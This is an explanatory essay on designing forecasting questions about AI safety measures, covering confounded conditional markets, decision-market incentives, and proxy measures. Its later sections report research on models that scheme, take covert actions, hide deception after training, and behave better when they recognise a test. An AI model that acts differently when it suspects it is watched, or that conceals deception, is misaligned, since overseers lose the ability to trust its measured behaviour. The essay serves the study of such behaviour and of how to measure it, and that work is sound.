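In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. In the other main task, agents built a news recommender that had to trade off popularity against avoiding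 misinformation, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

A team consisted of one manager and eight programmers. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single Mythos Preview agent. The researchers then tried more than a dozen changes to the team, with about 30 runs for each model and setup. Reviews of each other's work and a group chat did not reliably help. One of the more promising changes was to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to edit any file. These were the gains in safety score, in percentage points, over teams without a lead:

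| Model | Sepsis task | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +78.9 | +4.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | +37.6 | +7.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | +23.1 | +7.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +15.9 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| All five together | +26.4 | +1.5 |

The claim that a safety lead makes teams of agents safer is therefore well supported on one task and barely supported on the other. Adding a written safety specification to the lead worked more consistently, with overall gains of 31.8 and 8.5 points.

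To learn why the lead helped, Srinivasan and colleagues also had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, these behaviors accounted for 76% of the lead's gain. The researchers assigned the setups at random but could only observe the behaviors, so the evidence that the lead caused the gain is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. A question about whether the lead works is therefore easier to settle than one about why it works.

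Whether the result holds outside the Claude family is open, and a forecasting question could ask this:

> **Will a safety lead raise the sepsis safety score by at least 10 percentage points in teams of agents that do not use a Claude model?** A named laboratory will repeat the sepsis task from *Aligning AI Teams* with one named model from another developer, using the published data, instructions and team structure. It will complete 120 valid runs with a safety lead and 120 without, in random order. A run is valid unless it crashes or times out. The question resolves Yes if the average safety score is at least 10 percentage points higher with the lead and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Otherwise it resolves No. The laboratory will send all scores to the resolver by 30 June 2027, whatever the result. If it has not completed the runs by then, the question is annulled.

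The number of runs is based on the original data, in which safety scores on the sepsis task had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With that much variation, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power takes about 115 runs per group. The original 30 or so runs per group could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

Four of the five Claude models gained more than 10 points on this task, which gives forecasters a base rate of 80%. On the news recommender, none of the five gained that much. A question writer who wanted a Yes could get one by choosing the task, so a question meant to test the general claim should use both tasks, or a new one that neither side has tried.

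Two details could still mislead readers. The researchers' software works directly only with Anthropic's tools for building agents, so the laboratory would have to adapt it, and the question might resolve No because of the adaptation. The more serious problem is that a program can catch every case of sepsis by treating every patient, so a higher safety score may mean only that the team spent more money. That is a real change in priorities, which the original experiment set out to measure, but someone who wants better programs should also cap the average cost.

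### When nobody publishes the result

The draft question uses scores taken directly from the laboratory, but many questions depend on a published paper. Adding "resolves No if no result has appeared by the deadline" to such a question guarantees that it will resolve. However, the forecast then becomes a poor measure of whether the intervention works, because the question also resolves No if nothing is published in time.

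Suppose there is a 50% chance that the researchers publish in time, and an 80% chance that the measure succeeds if they do. The correct forecast is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Someone who sees only the question's title and the 40% is likely to conclude that forecasters expect the measure to fail, when they think it will probably work but the paper may be late. Readers can't work out the two probabilities from the forecast either, because certain publication and a 40% chance of success would also give 40%.

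Annulling the question if no result appears brings the forecast back to 80%. Whether the result will appear is also useful to know, so it can be a separate question.

Even the 80% applies only to experiments that get published, and researchers and companies may be quicker to publish good news. If half of the experiments are published and the measure would succeed in only 40% of the rest, its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. The best protection is to ask about experiments whose organizers have promised to release the result either way, and to collect forecasts before the organizers see it. Registering the design in advance also helps, because outsiders then know the experiment exists and can ask what happened to it. Viganola and colleagues decided beforehand to leave any untested hypothesis out of their analysis.

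### How well AI models predict experiments

Language models can also forecast experiments, and a question writer can use them cheaply to find drafts whose answers are too obvious. Their record has improved quickly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of AI research ideas, such as two methods of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models at the time did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search chose correctly 77% of the time. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for panels of five experts.

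By October 2026, general models could make useful predictions without such training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on how much each of 269 changes to machine-learning programs would raise or lower a score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in results. All five models underestimated large changes. When a score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. If the same bias affects safety experiments, a model will predict whether a sandbox helps more reliably than whether it cuts misbehavior by 80%.

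Past results improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rank experiments by expected gain. Giving a model records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In one of those settings, raising a model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Question writers can therefore list earlier tests of the same measure, with their counts, in the background section. Human forecasters would probably benefit too.

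Language models have had mixed success at predicting the results of experiments on people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated participants reproduced the direction of the effects in three foreign-policy experiments, though they could misjudge the size. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found that models failed to reproduce how two campaigns, in Ghana and Sweden, had changed people's vaccination behavior. Models' predictions may also be unreliable for questions about safety measures that depend on users, such as whether people read permission prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.

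A model's stated confidence may not reveal which of its forecasts to trust. On questions about experiments in the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however confident they were.

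## Conditional questions when no experiment will be run

Most safety measures never go through a randomized trial, so nobody measures the counterfactual. A question writer can still ask forecasters for the chance of an incident if a lab adopts a sandbox and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two can be far from the sandbox's actual effect, even when both forecasts are exactly right.

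### Conditional pairs

The resolver annuls a conditional question unless its stated condition comes true. Two such questions with opposite conditions make a conditional pair. Metaculus (2023) calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In its example, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Google's owner, Alphabet, would have a market value below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet being below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecasts for the condition that came true.

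A pair of conditional questions about sandboxing could ask whether a named lab will report an incident between July 2027 and June 2028. The first would apply if the lab sandboxes all its coding agents by the end of June 2027, and the second if it doesn't, so one of the two will always be annulled.

Metaculus recommends pairing events when one may lead to the other or when a single factor may drive both. Either kind of pair can produce a gap like the one between 56% and 44%, so the gap alone doesn't show whether Bing's growth would hurt Alphabet.

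### How a working sandbox can look useless

Imagine 200 labs, half of which run risky agents and half safe ones. A sandbox halves the yearly chance of an incident in both groups, from 40% to 20% in the risky labs and from 10% to 5% in the safe ones. The risky labs have more to fear, so 80% of them adopt a sandbox, compared with 20% of the safe labs. On average, the year then goes like this:

| | Labs with a sandbox | Labs with an incident | Labs without a sandbox | Labs with an incident |
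|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky agents | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Safe agents | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

For a lab of unknown type, the correct conditional forecasts are 17% with a sandbox and 16% without one. The sandbox appears slightly harmful because most labs that have one are risky. If a coin flip had decided which labs got a sandbox, each group would have had equal numbers of risky and safe labs, and the rates would have been 12.5% with a sandbox and 25% without.

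Better forecasters would not close this gap. Even a forecaster who knows every number in the example should answer 17% and 16%, because answering 12.5% and 25% would score worse on average.

The distortion can also make a measure look more effective than it is. If 80% of the safe labs and only 20% of the risky ones adopted the sandbox, the conditional forecasts would be 8% with the sandbox and 34% without it. The sandbox would seem to prevent about three quarters of incidents when it prevents half. Both patterns of adoption are plausible, since either frightened labs or careful ones may act first.

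Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor, here the riskiness of a lab's agents, affects both the decision and the outcome. The question writer could write separate pairs of questions for risky and safe labs, which would recover the halving in each group. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes this approach in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) but dislikes it. The writer has to split labs by every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome, but not by anything the decision itself changes, such as the amount of work a lab gives its agents after sandboxing them. The resolver would also need public evidence of which labs were risky, and labs seldom publish that.

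### What a decision reveals

Dynomight argues that conditional prediction markets have the same weakness as observational studies. The organizer of such a market cancels all trades if the condition isn't met. At best, the price equals P(incident | sandbox), the chance of an incident given that somebody observes a sandbox. A decision maker needs P(incident | do(sandbox)), the chance of an incident if somebody installs a sandbox regardless of the circumstances. In the example, the first probability is 17% and the second is 12.5%.

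Anders_H made this point in 2015, before Dynomight's post. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses an invented case in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power influences both a US election and the risk of a nuclear attack.

A 2022 prediction market shows how hard the two quantities are to separate. Traders using play money gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and prices in related markets implied 5.4% if it didn't. The gap could reflect an expectation that NATO and Russian planes would clash over the zone. It could also reflect a belief that leaders willing to declare one would take other risks too, such as sending in tanks.

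A lab's decision to adopt a sandbox could similarly reveal a danger that outsiders wouldn't otherwise know about. For example, the lab's agents might have just come close to causing serious damage.

The outcome can also cause the decision. If a question covers adoption and incidents in the same calendar year, some labs will have an incident in March and install a sandbox in April in response. The writer can prevent this by setting the adoption date before the period in which incidents count, as in the pair about July 2027. Dynomight recommends this but notes that it does not address hidden common causes. For example, a near miss in May could still explain both a sandbox in June and an incident in August.

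### Letting the forecasts decide

Hidden reasons for a decision would matter less if the forecasts determined it. In a decision market, an organizer opens one conditional market for each possible action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels the trades in the other markets. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), the economist Hanson traces the idea to his own 1999 article. "Futarchy" is his name for government by this method.

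Dynomight argued in 2025 that letting market prices make the decision does not solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price when the market closes is flipped. Its contracts pay $1 for heads, and traders who bought the other coin's contracts get their money back. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, it will be flipped and they will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get a refund.

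Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money platform Manifold, set up this market and promised to reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the platform's newsletter, reports that the price of coin B soon reached 90%. After the reveal, the prices were right again, so the final choice was sound. Dynomight replied with a version in which the market might close on any day, with or without a reveal, so coin B can still be overpriced when the decision is made.

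Dynomight also claimed that no change to the payouts can repair such a market. Suppose a lab will install a sandbox only if the closing price implies at least a 50% chance of a year without incidents, and will otherwise cancel all trades and refund the traders. Two traders agree on how likely the price is to reach 50% and on everything that would follow if it did, but disagree about how well the sandbox would work if the price ended lower. Because trades are refunded in that case, both traders expect the same profit from any given bid, so they will bid the same amount even though their overall estimates of the sandbox differ. No payout formula can reveal that difference, because the payout would have to depend on how the sandbox would have worked in a lab that never installed it.

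This reasoning holds only if the lab never installs the sandbox after a low price, even at random.

### How defenders of decision markets reply

Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. Hanson argues that the bias arises because new information appears after traders set a price but before somebody decides. The organizer can avoid this by announcing the decision just before making it and by letting people with inside information trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organizer can hold a new market before each possible decision date, with "wait" as one of the options.

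Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* also argues that the bias seldom reverses the advice. Its example is a company deciding whether to keep or dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only roughly what the company would be worth in each case, while the board knows exactly. In the worst version, the company should dismiss the executive but the conditional prices favor keeping them. Hanson repeated the calculation for other relationships between the two values and concluded that such reversals are rare.

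The Manifold newsletter calls the coin example artificial because it requires exactly known odds, a scheduled revelation about one option, and a market that alone determines the decision. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which can distort elections without making them worthless. It also describes a best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's traders chose each move by decision market and beat their human opponent 4–3, though the newsletter's author doubts this was a meaningful test.

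The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Both accept that prices go wrong when information arrives between the forecast and the decision, and that making the decision at random prevents this. They disagree about how often the problem matters in practice. It probably matters often for public questions about an AI lab, because the lab may decide months after the forecasts, using internal tests that no outsider has seen, and has no obligation to follow the forecasts.

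### Forecasters with a reason to mislead

So far we have assumed that forecasters are honest. Othman and Sandholm showed formally in 2010 that forecasters may gain by lying when their forecasts influence a decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a manager who must hire one of two developers and wants the project finished on time. The markets currently give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

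If the expert only corrects A's forecast to 70%, the manager hires B, whose forecast is still higher, and cancels the market on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast down to 69%, the manager hires A, and the expert earns a reward for improving A's forecast. The expert loses nothing on the false forecast about B because the manager cancels that market. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, this incentive exists because the organizer cancels some of the markets and the prices affect which ones.

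A lab that asked its staff to compare two sandboxes could have the same problem, because an engineer who knew something new about the weaker sandbox would earn a reward only if the lab chose that sandbox.

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. The manager chooses at random, using known probabilities that may strongly favor the better forecast but give every option some chance. The manager then divides each expert's score by the probability of the action taken. If the manager takes action a with probability dₐ, and the ordinary score for the forecast about that action is sₐ, the expected total is

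Σ dₐ × (sₐ / dₐ) = Σ sₐ.

The probabilities cancel out, so experts can't raise their expected score by influencing the decision. They do best by reporting what they believe about each option, just as they would if the manager could observe every option's result.

The hiring example shows the difference. The table gives the expert's expected reward, measured as the improvement in Brier score over the existing forecasts.

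| Expert's report | Favorite always hired | Favorite hired 95% of the time, scores divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | 0 | 0.010 |
| Misleading: A 70%, B 69% | 0.010 | −0.002 |

Under the second rule, the false forecast about B has a 5% chance of counting, and if it does, it counts twenty times over.

Chen and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can make honesty the only best strategy if some action has no chance of being chosen. Their proof, like Dynomight's later argument, uses the fact that when two experts disagree only about an action nobody will take, the same report has the same expected reward for both.

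### What randomizing costs

The decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. Suppose a risky lab from the earlier example has a 20% chance of an incident with a sandbox and a 40% chance without one. If the lab wants a sandbox but agrees to go without one with 5% probability, its overall chance of an incident rises from 20% to 21%. That may be acceptable for minor incidents, but few people would agree to it if an incident could kill someone.

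Forecasters also have to believe that the decision maker will act on a random choice. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible", and see this as an obstacle to using decision markets in practice. A public lottery with an outside witness would help, though the lab could still reverse the decision later.

Low probabilities also make the payments volatile. The organizer multiplies every reward for an action by 20 if the action has a 5% chance of being chosen, and by 100 if it has a 1% chance. A limited budget therefore sets a minimum probability. If an organizer has $20,000 and could owe $1,000 on each action before the multiplication, every action must have at least a 5% chance.

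*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the scheme to ordinary trading. If the organizer has a 5% chance of taking an action, a contract on that action pays $20 if the organizer takes it and the predicted outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. Traders pay in advance, so they can't owe money later, but most contracts on unlikely actions will expire worthless.

Some designs reduce the number of random decisions. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die after the forecasts are in. On a roll of 1 to 19, the organizer annuls all forecasts and decides freely, using them as advice. On a 20, the organizer decides by coin flip and scores the forecasts. Forecasters then have reason to predict the results of a random choice, even though one is unlikely. But the forecasts have a 95% chance of being annulled, so the organizer would have to offer much larger rewards to get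 the same effort.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the organizer would otherwise approve, which is usually less burdensome than making unwanted changes. Suppose one company owned all 200 labs in the example and randomly refused 5 of the 100 requests for a sandbox. On average, four of those five labs would be risky and one safe, so their average chance of an incident would be 34%. The labs that received a sandbox would still average 17%, so comparing the two groups would show that the sandbox halves the risk.

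The question must be conditional on the random refusal itself, as a reader commented under Hanson's post. A question about all labs without a sandbox would mix the five labs that were refused one with the 100 that never asked. Their combined rate would be 16.9%, which would again hide the effect.

Chance may occasionally settle a decision that nobody can randomize. Dynomight cites Hanson's idea of a market on an election that counts only if the vote is very close, because luck then largely decides the winner. A question writer could similarly ask what will happen to incident reports if a bill requiring sandboxes passes or fails by one or two votes. But close votes are rare, and a bitterly contested law may have different effects from one with broad support.

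The most practical design for safety research may be one that Dynomight proposed for expensive trials. Funders would collect forecasts on 100 possible randomized trials, run five chosen at random, and score the forecasts on those five. They could then use the forecasts on the other 95 to choose further trials. A funder with a list of possible tests of sandboxes, monitors and other safeguards could do the same. Every forecast would be about the result of an experiment, but the funder would pay to run only a few of the experiments.

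### A survey about biosecurity safeguards

Some conditional forecasts concern events that nobody would test in a randomized experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then gave new estimates for various combinations of AI capabilities and safeguards.

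The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize the influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first would require developers of advanced AI models to keep them proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second would legally require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

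On these medians, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI capability adds. Governments are more likely to demand safeguards when AI looks dangerous, so answers to a simple question about risk "with safeguards" would partly reflect that greater danger. The design addresses this confounder by having respondents assume the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. Respondents could still have imagined that a world with strict laws differed in other ways, for example because it had already suffered a smaller attack.

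Only some of these estimates can ever receive a score:

| Forecast | Median | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic in 2028 | 0.3% (experts) | After 2028, whatever happens |
| Epidemic, if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% (experts) | Only if AI does so |
| Epidemic, with both safeguards as well | 0.4% (experts) | Only if AI does so and both safeguards are in place |
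| Reduction in risk caused by the safeguards | 0.85 points (difference between medians) | Never |
| When AI will match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | After 2030 (all respondents) | Already |

The reduction can't be scored because 2028 will happen only once, either with the safeguards or without them. Even for the estimates that are scored, the scores will be weak evidence of accuracy because the outcome is so rare.

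The forecast about the virology test soon proved wrong. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so as of April 2025.

That result matters for the risk estimates because the survey had also used the virology test as a condition. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Someone who held both median views, 0.3% overall and 1.5% under this condition, could consistently give the condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Now that AI has met the condition, that person should move toward 1.5% or explain why the earlier estimate was wrong.

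People have learned that o3 passed the test, and a conditional forecast is the right tool for updating on that news, including whatever it implies about AI's other abilities. But the estimates for the safeguards are supposed to guide a decision, so they need to describe the safeguards' effects.

Researchers could partly check the conditional forecasts without waiting for an epidemic. AI has now passed the test, so they could ask the same experts for their current estimates. If the experts still said 0.3%, there would be less reason to trust their forecasts about the safeguards.

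### Choosing safety projects by market

Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes an attempt to use conditional markets to choose which research projects to run. Geodesic, an AI safety startup, had agreed to mentor projects in a training program in Cambridge, England. It published nine proposals in three groups, opened markets on Manifold, and planned to run the project with the best forecasts in each group. One proposal was to study whether models that fake good behavior during training keep their original goals. Another was to test how well monitoring models detect sabotaged research.

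Geodesic found no single measure of a good project, so it averaged the forecasts for several yes-or-no outcomes:

- The project produces a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month.
- If there is a post, it gains at least 150 upvotes in its first month.
- The project produces a paper on the preprint server arXiv within nine months.
- If there is a paper, one of three leading machine-learning conferences accepts it within six months.
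- If there is a paper, it receives at least ten citations within a year.

Anyone can check these outcomes, but they measure how other researchers receive the work rather than whether it makes AI safer. One commenter worried that using upvotes as a target would encourage people to chase them. Geodesic answered that it was using them only to choose among a few ideas, and that using several measures limited the influence of each.

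The averaging has a less obvious flaw. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of producing a paper and a 60% chance of acceptance if it does, while another has chances of 30% and 95%. The second project has the higher average, 62.5% against 60%, but it is less likely to end with an accepted paper, at 28.5% against 36%. Multiplying the two chances, or asking directly about an accepted paper, would avoid this.

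A commenter asked whether Geodesic would randomize some of its choices, as Dynomight recommends. Geodesic declined, arguing that the options were all of a similar kind, that the market would make the decision, and that the mentors were trading too, as Hanson advises. Those are sensible answers to the problem of hidden information, because prices could reflect what the best-informed people knew about the projects. But they don't address the problem that Othman and Sandholm found. Geodesic was going to choose the project with the highest average and cancel the other markets, so a trader could still profit by pushing down the price of a rival project.

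The organizer, JasonB, announced the project selected through the markets in each group: one on models that fake good behavior, one on whether language models can monitor their own predictions, and one on models that resist generalizing beyond the tasks humans can oversee well. Manifold's markets on the other six projects were to resolve as N/A, while those on the selected three stayed locked until their outcomes were known. The projects began in December 2025, so the citation counts may not be settled until September 2027.

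Those outcomes can show how accurate the forecasts were for the three chosen projects, but not whether the market chose well, because nobody will learn how the other six would have done under the same mentors. Some randomization would have provided evidence on this while still usually selecting the favorite. In a group of three, Geodesic could have given the favorite a 90% chance and the other two 5% each.

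Other organizations ask for the effect directly. In *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), an employee of FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, explains that a simple conditional forecast would overstate what a donation achieves, because the donation is itself evidence that the project looked promising. The company had its AI estimate the chance of success for 18 AI safety proposals if one donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The estimates for giving nothing allowed for other donors stepping in.

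For ControlAI, a campaign group, success meant getting 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States to back its statements by the end of 2028. The estimated chance of success rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with the full $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, success meant citations in two official government proceedings, and the estimated chance rose only from 78% to 81%.

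This wording covers what a donor needs to know, but scoring can't ensure that the answers are accurate. The donor will give each project only one level of funding, so at most one of its three estimates can be scored. An AI could get all 18 scored estimates right and still be wrong about every effect.

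## Measuring misbehavior in tests and in deployment

Like the upvotes and citations in Geodesic's markets, a misbehavior rate from a test is a proxy. It is a good one if it correlates with the harm that agents do in real work and also captures the intervention's effect on that harm. Doctors have learned from painful experience that a proxy can correlate with an outcome without capturing a treatment's effect on it.

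### The heart drugs that improved the proxy

Medical researchers call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new drug only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a trial that justified using blood pressure with evidence from 123 earlier drug trials with 613,815 participants. In those trials, larger reductions in blood pressure were associated with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths.

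Irregular heartbeats seemed to offer a similar shortcut. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. Patients received encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, according to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* reports that the treatment suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths from heart-rhythm problems.

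A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, shows how far apart the two outcomes can be. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives these figures:

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe irregular rhythms in week six | 2 of 24 (8%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Deaths by week six | 9 of 48 (19%) | 1 of 47 (2%) |

A forecasting question about irregular rhythms would have resolved in the drug's favor. The rhythm figures also exclude everyone who died or dropped out before the recording.

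*The Evolving Scenario in the Assessment of Radiological Response for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* explains that researchers have to validate a surrogate both within and across trials. Within a trial, they check whether patients with worse surrogate results have worse outcomes. Across trials, they check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. For AI, knowing that models which misbehave more in a test also misbehave more in real use is helpful, but a question about an intervention depends on whether interventions that lower the test rate also lower the real one. Both rates have been published for only a few interventions.

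A sandbox could also affect harm in ways a test wouldn't record. For example, users who trust the sandbox may give the agent passwords they would otherwise withhold.

### How optimizing a measure weakens it

A proxy can stop working once developers try to improve their scores on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Luck alone can cause this. Suppose a developer tries 20 sandbox configurations, all with a true misbehavior rate of 2%, and runs each 500 times. About three times in four, the best-looking configuration will have a measured rate of 1% or less. Publishing only that result would make it look as if the developer had halved misbehavior. New runs would correct the mistake, because the luck wouldn't carry over.

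Rerunning a test doesn't help if training has changed what it measures. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that training against deception may remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. Models can also learn the conventions of testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without mentioning that they might be in a test.

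A forecasting question can add to this pressure if a developer wants a particular answer and knows the tasks in advance. The tester can reduce the risk by keeping the tasks secret until the developer has finished the model.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a particular threat to questions about safety interventions. An intervention can lower measured misbehavior by making the model better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes a task for real work, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of the test runs, the measured rate is

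a × 1% + (1 − a) × 10%.

If training raises *a* from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, a reduction of about two thirds. In real work, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate stays close to 10%.

Sandboxing could have this effect without any training. An agent that finds no network connection and an almost empty disk might conclude that it is in a test and behave better as a result.

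Ordinary training can increase awareness of being tested too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The later version mentioned being in a test about twice as often. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. A question that relied on that assessment would probably have been annulled.

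### The anti-scheming training study

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, faced this problem in 2025 when they tried to train models not to scheme. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other goal. As a proxy for scheming, they counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

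Researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations built independently of the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The trained models also recognized tests more often. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Awareness of being tested therefore probably explains some of the drop from 13% to 0.4%, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

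On chats representative of real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a relative reduction of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 on the scheming tests. OpenAI cautions that the two figures come from different methods and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller on the chats. Still, the question "Will this training cut deception by at least 90%?" would have resolved Yes on the tests and No on the chats.

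Results from other experiments differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which a model's remarks about being in a test had little effect on its behavior, and another in which such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Both effects could be real, since the studies used different models and benchmarks.

Researchers can also suppress test awareness inside a model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that it had been behaving well because it suspected a test.

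Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, offer another explanation for results like this. In the model QwQ-32B, they fixed the values of 5,000 neurons associated with remarks about testing. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. The remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusals. Suppressing awareness of testing can therefore also make a model less cautious, so it may misbehave more in these experiments than it would in real use.

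Editing the written reasoning avoids this side effect but can't remove awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. After they removed every remark about testing that they could detect in their main model, a gap of 7 percentage points remained between test-like and real-looking tasks. Unspoken awareness can therefore still distort the answer to a question that counts only runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. Tasks that look like real work give better protection.

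### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses real conversations instead of invented tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Take a past ChatGPT conversation, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages.
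2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an AI judge with fixed instructions check the reply for each kind of misbehavior.
4. Use the share of replies with that misbehavior as the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same judge and instructions to the new model's real conversations.

The team made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4, ranging from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. They registered the forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and registered new ones on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then people had been using the model for weeks, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, including those from retrospective tests on earlier GPT-5 models.

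The replayed conversations didn't look much like tests. When asked to sort its own transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for the traditional evaluations.

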